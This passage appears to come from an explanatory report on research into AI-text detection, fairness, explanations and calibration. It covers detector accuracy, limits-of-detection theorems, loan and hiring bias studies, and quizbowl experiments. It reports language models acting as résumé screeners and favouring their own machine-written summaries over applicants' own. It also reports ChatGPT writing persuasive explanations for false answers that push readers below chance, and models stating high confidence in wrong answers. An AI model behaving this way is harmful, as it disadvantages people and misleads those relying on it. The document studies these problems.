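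The equal scores are good evidence that grammatical mistakes don't affect Binoculars. They are weaker evidence that non-native writers face no extra risk, because the test had no comparison group of native speakers. People wrote all the essays, so an accuracy of 99.67% means a false positive rate of 0.33%. That would be 3,300 wrong flags per million essays, compared with 100 at the headline rate.

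In other languages, the detector mostly errs in the opposite direction, by missing machine-written text. Binoculars had poor recall in Bulgarian, Urdu, Russian and Arabic, while its false positive rates stayed low. Hans and colleagues suspected that the Falcon models were too weak in these languages and that a better multilingual pair would help. In 2026, Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars with the Falcon pair detected only about 15% of the machine-written text in their non-English benchmark, so they used it only on English pages.

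Binoculars also flagged three of eleven famous texts, including the US Constitution, which had the lowest score at 0.76. The Constitution is very predictable to language models because they have memorised it. The score measures how likely a similar model would be to produce a text, so human writing that models can recite looks machine-made. This may be fine for catching plagiarism, since a student who submits a famous text as their own didn't write it either. It would be a nuisance for a developer who wants to remove machine-written text from training data.

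### Two arguments about the limits of detection

In spring 2023, before the TRAILS award began, a Maryland group that included Feizi doubted that detectors could keep working as language models improved, while another Maryland group that included Huang was optimistic. Neither group's paper mentions the award.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), including Feizi, made the pessimistic case in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* Their argument uses total variation distance (TV), the largest difference, across all sets of texts, between two sources' probabilities of producing a text in the set. If 70% of machine texts and 40% of human texts contain a certain phrase, TV is at least 0.3. TV ranges from 0, when both sources have the same probability of producing each text, to 1, when they never produce the same text.

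A detector picks out a set of texts to flag, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Averaging this limit over all possible false positive rates gives their theorem:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. When TV is 0.1, the best possible detector has an AUROC of about 0.6. A detector can catch 90% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1% only if TV is at least 0.89.

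To conclude that detection will get harder, Sadasivan and colleagues needed both the theorem and the assumption that better models imitate human writing more closely, so that TV shrinks. They found this pattern in artificial data and in successively larger versions of GPT-2, but acknowledged that TV is extremely hard to estimate for real text. They noted that a watermark can keep TV high, because it is designed to make machine text differ from human text.

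In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), who include Huang, accepted the theorem but pointed out that it applies to one text at a time. If a detector has several independent texts from the same source, what matters is the distance between whole collections, and this approaches 1 as the collections grow. They proved that detection is possible for any TV above zero. The number of texts needed to reach an AUROC of *A* is on the order of

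(1 / TV²) × ln(1 / (1 − *A*))

For a TV of 0.1 and an AUROC of 0.9, this comes to 230 texts. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so 230 is a rough guide, but halving TV still quadruples the number of texts needed. If the texts depend on one another, as sentences on the same topic do, the detector needs more of them. In one experiment, using two texts instead of one raised a simple detector's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

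The two results are compatible, and which one matters depends on the situation. A social network may have hundreds of posts from an account it suspects is a bot. A teacher often has a single essay, and can't assume that the same source wrote everything a student has handed in. Both theorems are also about the best possible detector, which would need to know the exact probabilities of all human and machine texts, so real detectors will do worse.

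### Detecting newer models

The assumption that models would come to write like people has not held up well so far, at least for unedited text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts and 200 texts written by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The detectors caught every machine-written text and flagged none of the human ones. By the theorem of Sadasivan and colleagues, this result would be very unlikely unless TV was close to 1 for these kinds of text. However, the sample is too small to establish a very low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 200.

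Binoculars seems to have aged less well. Jiang, Schwab and Li used it as a baseline for their own detector in *SPADE* (November 2026). Even at a false positive rate of 5%, 500 times the rate in the original tests, Binoculars caught only 33.4% of the machine texts on one benchmark and 37.1% on another, while the new detector caught 92.9% and 84.0%. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Binoculars, because the team seems to have replaced its pair of Falcon models with newer Qwen models. The benchmarks date from 2025 and 2024, so the results don't cover the models of 2026. Still, a separate ranking of seven detectors in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also put Pangram and GPTZero at the top and Binoculars outside the first four.

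*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that detectors trained on examples could come close to the best benchmark scores and then fail on unfamiliar subjects or on text from a different language model. A high score may therefore mean only that the detector has learned patterns specific to one dataset.

An imperfect detector can still be useful for estimating overall percentages. To get their figure of 24%, Visokay and colleagues ran Binoculars on English pages and an open version of Pangram on pages in all languages. They used pages from before 2022, when there was little machine-written text, to help estimate how often each detector was wrong, then corrected the overall percentage. This method can't identify which pages the detectors got wrong.

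### Text that people have edited

People often edit what a model has written, so the result is partly human and partly machine-made. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), including Daumé, studied such text in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, which lists award 2229885. They asked volunteers to write texts in which personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apology letters, and analysed the work of 81 of them. Each person wrote some texts alone. For the others, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft from the person's notes, and the person spent at least two minutes editing it.

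The team measured style with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar styles get similar lists. Editing moved the drafts towards the person's own style by 0.55 standard deviations and away from the language model's style by 0.41. But the edited texts were still 1.43 standard deviations closer to the model's style than to the person's unassisted writing. They also resembled other people's edited drafts more than they resembled what the same person had written alone.

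The participants did not seem to notice, rating their edited drafts as just as true to their style as the texts they had written alone. Of the 81 participants, 58 said they would prefer to work this way in future. The program may be detecting features that don't matter to the writers. It also had only two unassisted texts per person for comparison, written for different tasks from the edited ones, so it may have underestimated how much of the person's style came through. Baumler told TRAILS, in *When AI Writes for You, Can It Still Sound Like You?* (2026), that researchers should not imply that "the model knows what you sound like better than you do".

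*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compared human writing with text that eight language models had written or edited. Text the models had written differed consistently from human writing, mainly in its entropy and range of vocabulary. Human text that a model had edited lacked this pattern and was much harder to tell from unedited human text. This is a problem for any institution that allows people to polish their work with AI but not to generate it. The conclusion of one 2026 study of peer review is its title, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*.

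## Fair decisions, useful explanations and stated confidence

When an AI system helps decide who gets a loan or a job interview, researchers usually measure its fairness as a gap between groups. The gap can be in selection rates (how often the system picks people from each group) or error rates (how often it is wrong about them).

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and a program accepts 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The gap in selection rates is 20 percentage points. Suppose also that 70 of the men and 50 of the women would repay, and that the program accepts 56 of those men and 35 of those women. Among applicants who would repay, it accepts 80% of the men and 70% of the women, a gap of 10 points. The first comparison tests for statistical parity, also called demographic parity, and the second tests for equal opportunity. A system can pass one test and fail the other. The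 same arithmetic applies to other kinds of error, such as when a text detector wrongly flags more essays by non-native speakers than by native speakers.

### Hiring tools that favour machine-written text

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) applied both tests to an unusual pair of groups, résumés written by people and those written by language models. Jiannan Xu works at Maryland's business school, and TRAILS publicised the study. However, the paper's main text does not mention award 2229885, so its tie to the institute is loose.

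The team started with 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models came into wide use. Nine models each wrote a new version of the summary at the top of every résumé, using the rest of the document as their source. Each model then acted as a recruiter, comparing the applicant's summary with its own version, in random order, and picking the stronger one.

Eight of the nine models picked their own version more often, by 26 to 98 percentage points. Part of this gap could be deserved, because a language model may write a clearer summary. Xu and colleagues therefore adjusted for features such as length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. For the larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the remaining gap was 67 to 82 points. Xu and colleagues call these figures percentages, which makes them easy to misread. A gap of 82 points means GPT-4o would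 pick its own version about 91% of the time and an equally good human one about 9% of the time.

The adjustment can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so the team also asked 18 people to judge samples of the pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3 70B still tended to pick their own versions when the human judges preferred the applicant's. This supports the main result, though the sample was small.

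There is better evidence that models favour machine-written text in general than that they favour their own. GPT-4o tended to pick DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. Once the team used human judgements of quality, none of the three models showed a statistically significant preference for its own work over another model's.

The team simulated shortlists in 24 occupations to estimate the effect on applicants. Five candidates, each with a human-written and a machine-written résumé, competed for four interviews. The machine-written résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in business fields such as sales and accounting. No real employer took part, and real applicants differ in ways that may matter more than style. But if real hiring shows a similar bias, applicants who can't or won't use a language model could be at a disadvantage.

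Xu and colleagues tried two fixes. The first was an instruction not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written the text. The second was a majority vote among the model and two small models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, that showed little of this bias. The table gives the gap in percentage points after adjusting for quality.

| Model | No fix | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
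| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

Voting looks better in the table, but these figures don't measure whether it picks good candidates, which an employer would also need to know. Even choosing candidates by coin toss would give a gap of zero. With voting, two small models can outvote the large one, and they may be poor judges of a résumé.

Before the institute was founded, Dooley, Downing and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*, gave 545 people and a range of algorithms the same questions about photographs of celebrities. The algorithms were more accurate than the people but biased to a similar degree. Both generally did worse on women and on people with darker skin. However, the commercial systems made too few mistakes for the team to assess their bias.

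### Explanations and biased loans

One way to deal with a biased system is to have it explain its outputs to a person who makes the final decision. An explanation can describe how a model reached an output, and it can help someone decide well. But an accurate description may still lead people to worse decisions, as Daumé and his co-authors found in a study of loans.

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. They added an invented gender or university to real loan records and trained a model that was biased against women. Some participants saw the applicant's gender. Others saw the university instead, which was a proxy for gender because some were women's colleges. The acknowledgments do not name the award, so this counts as work by TRAILS members.

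Each participant judged ten applicants with the model's prediction in view. The model approved three of the five men and two of the five women in each set. The women's approval rate was 67% of the men's, below the 80% that US anti-discrimination guidelines use as a threshold for evidence of harm. About 60% of the participants also saw a chart of how much each fact about the applicant had pushed the prediction towards "complete" or "late". The model was simple enough for the chart to be accurate.

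The researchers then told everyone that the model had failed the 80% test. Some of those who saw universities also learned which colleges were associated with women, while the rest got only a general warning about proxies. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The six conditions differed in the feature shown, whether charts were included and the kind of disclosure.

The table shows how participants' views and decisions changed. The fairness rating is how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the model was fair across genders. Parity is the women's acceptance rate divided by the men's. For the university groups, "Disclosure" includes the facts about women's colleges.

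| Change | Rating, gender shown | Rating, university shown | Parity, gender shown | Parity, university shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | −0.89 | not significant | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Adding disclosure, without explanations | not significant | −0.42 | not significant | not significant |
| Adding disclosure, with explanations | not significant | −0.66 | not significant | +0.16 |
| Adding both | −1.01 | −0.46 | not significant | not significant |

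Explanations helped people notice the bias when the chart listed gender, but not when it listed a university. In both cases, they also made people's decisions less fair. The acceptance rate for women was lower among participants who saw explanations, by 13 percentage points with gender and 7 with university, while the rate for men barely changed. The charts seem to have given people reasons to agree with the model, and one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

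Disclosure reversed the loss of fairness in the university groups, but people who got both explanations and disclosure made decisions about as fair as people who got neither. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two to help people notice hidden bias, not to correct it. People made fairer decisions than the model alone in every condition.

Explanations also raised accuracy, by 4 points with gender and 2 with university. But the researchers had constructed the data so that women repaid less often, which made rejecting more women look accurate. The participants were members of the public, and loan officers who know the law might be more suspicious of a chart that counts gender against an applicant.

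### Explanations that are convincingly wrong

The explanations in the loan study accurately described a biased model. Language models can also write fluent arguments for false answers. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested how people respond to such arguments. Daumé and Jordan Boyd-Graber, a Maryland computer scientist, are co-authors, and the acknowledgments list award 2229885.

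The team asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool others. The participants were split evenly into five groups. One group saw only the claim. The other four also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), both of these, or two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing for the claim and one against it.

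Accuracy was 59% with no help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. The explanation was also much faster, at about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But the averages hide a large difference between claims that ChatGPT got right and claims that it got wrong:

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
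| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than chance. ChatGPT's answers were right 78% of the time, so someone who accepted all of them would have done better than the average participant who read the explanations.

Showing both sides raised readers' accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, but lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right, since readers then had to work out which argument to believe. On these figures, showing both sides improves average accuracy only if the model is wrong more than 40% of the time. It may still be the better choice when a mistake would do serious harm, but Wikipedia passages did about as well on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong and somewhat better on the others.

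Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5, so the average result would probably be better now. But people may not have become better at spotting the mistakes that remain, and they may check less carefully if the model is usually right.

### Explanations that fit people's values

David Broniatowski, who leads TRAILS's sense-making thrust, and the Cornell psychologist Valerie Reyna have a seed grant, awarded in August 2026, to study why people react differently to the same AI success or failure. They will use reports from a public database of AI incidents. According to TRAILS, they want to know whether meaningful explanations suited to different worldviews rebuild trust better than detailed technical information alone.

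The loan study gives some support to the idea that technical detail isn't enough. One participant suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college and worried about discrimination, but couldn't tell from the charts whether it was happening. People who knew which colleges were associated with women could interpret the charts and act on them.

The new project has not yet reported results. It would be more informative if it also tested whether people trust the right systems, since an explanation that fits someone's values may persuade them whether or not the system deserves their trust.

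### Calibration and quizbowl

People could more easily decide when to rely on a system if it stated how likely it was to be right. NSF required systems to estimate their own reliability in each situation. Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, about 90 of them will be correct.

Boyd-Graber studies calibration with quizbowl, a trivia contest in which a moderator reads clues that start hard and get easier. A player can buzz in at any time but loses points for a wrong answer. Good players therefore need to know a lot and judge how sure they are.

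Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, turned the game into a benchmark of 243 questions and held live matches between 17 human teams and three language models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B. Boyd-Graber is a co-author, but the paper acknowledges an NSF graduate fellowship and not the TRAILS award. To measure calibration, the team gives a model's answer after each clue a value of

(1 − *h*) × *g* × *c*

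where *h* is the share of human teams that have already answered correctly, *g* is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and *c* is the model's confidence. A wrong answer with 90% confidence counts as −0.9 if no human team has the answer yet, but only −0.45 if half of them do. The measure therefore punishes confident mistakes most when people are least able to catch them. The team averages these values over a question and converts the result into an error score.

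The people were generally less accurate than the best models but better calibrated. When they knew the answer, they were usually more than 50% likely to buzz, compared with under 45% for the models. The models were also more likely to buzz with a wrong answer. One player said the models "obviously knew a lot" but were bad at gauging how well they knew it.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) teamed people with AI agents in 24 quiz matches. Boyd-Graber's University of Maryland page lists the paper under the TRAILS award. The matches involved 23 experienced players and 16 agents, which entrants in an open competition had built from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An agent could buzz on its own during the opening questions, unless its team muted it. On the bonus questions that followed, the people first agreed on an answer, then saw two agents' answers, confidence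 scores and explanations before making a final choice.

The people were wrong on 20.0% of their buzzes and the agents on 29.4%. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a question about a large-headed man with a multi-coloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the agent's team muted it for the rest of the game. Muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, although 73% of the muting decisions came later than they should have.

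On the bonus questions, mixed teams did better than people or AI alone. People failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of cases and replaced their own correct answer with a wrong one from the AI in 1.7%. When one of the two agents agreed with a wrong answer, the rate of missed corrections rose to 64.5%. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question led people to abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

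These players trusted the AI too little, unlike the fact-checkers in the ChatGPT study, who trusted it too much. The players were experts and committed to an answer before they saw any advice, while many of the fact-checkers knew nothing about the topic. Guidance on how much to trust AI may therefore need to differ for experts and beginners.

When people and agents disagreed, the agents' confidence scores were almost useless for telling who was right. This can happen even if a model is well calibrated overall. Suppose it gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 90 are right. If a good human team disputes 20 of them, including all ten mistakes, the model is right in only half the disputes. A single calibration score can hide this, which is why NSF's phrase about each situation matters.

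The writers designed the questions to be difficult for AI, and many of the models are now old, so the error rates are weak evidence of how well today's best systems answer ordinary questions.

### Measurement with NIST

According to TRAILS's *Research* page, NIST officials will help develop the measures, benchmarks, testbeds and certification methods that NSF asked for. TRAILS's *Operationalizing the Measure Function of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* describes a workshop on the part of the framework that deals with testing and evaluation. TRAILS held the workshop with the Federation of American Scientists and a safety research centre at Northwestern University. Participants from industry, government and universities discussed how to test AI systems in their social setting, including how to turn qualitative findings into scores.

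TRAILS and NIST do not appear to have published a joint benchmark, testbed or certification method. NIST has its own evaluation programme, ARIA, which adds adversarial testing and field trials with people to the usual benchmarks. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* presents it as NIST's work.

Boyd-Graber's group has produced measures under the TRAILS award. One from 2025 evaluates topic models (programs that sort large collections of documents into themes) by how much people learn from using them. Older programs did well, newer ones based on language models sometimes produced made-up content, and a version that kept a person involved did best.

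Laura Fichtner, a postdoctoral researcher at TRAILS, argued in 2026 that evaluating AI takes more than technical metrics. According to the TRAILS summary, Fichtner calls for participatory methods that include diverse viewpoints, alongside the national standards now under development. *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, a perspective in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, supports involving the public because AI systems often adapt to their social context, and that context shapes their results.

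The loan example at the start of this section shows where such methods could help. A statistician can report a gap of 20 points on one measure and 10 on another, but can't settle which gap matters more. Applicants may have views on this that developers don't share. But two groups of applicants may disagree, and a certification method needs one standard for every system it covers.
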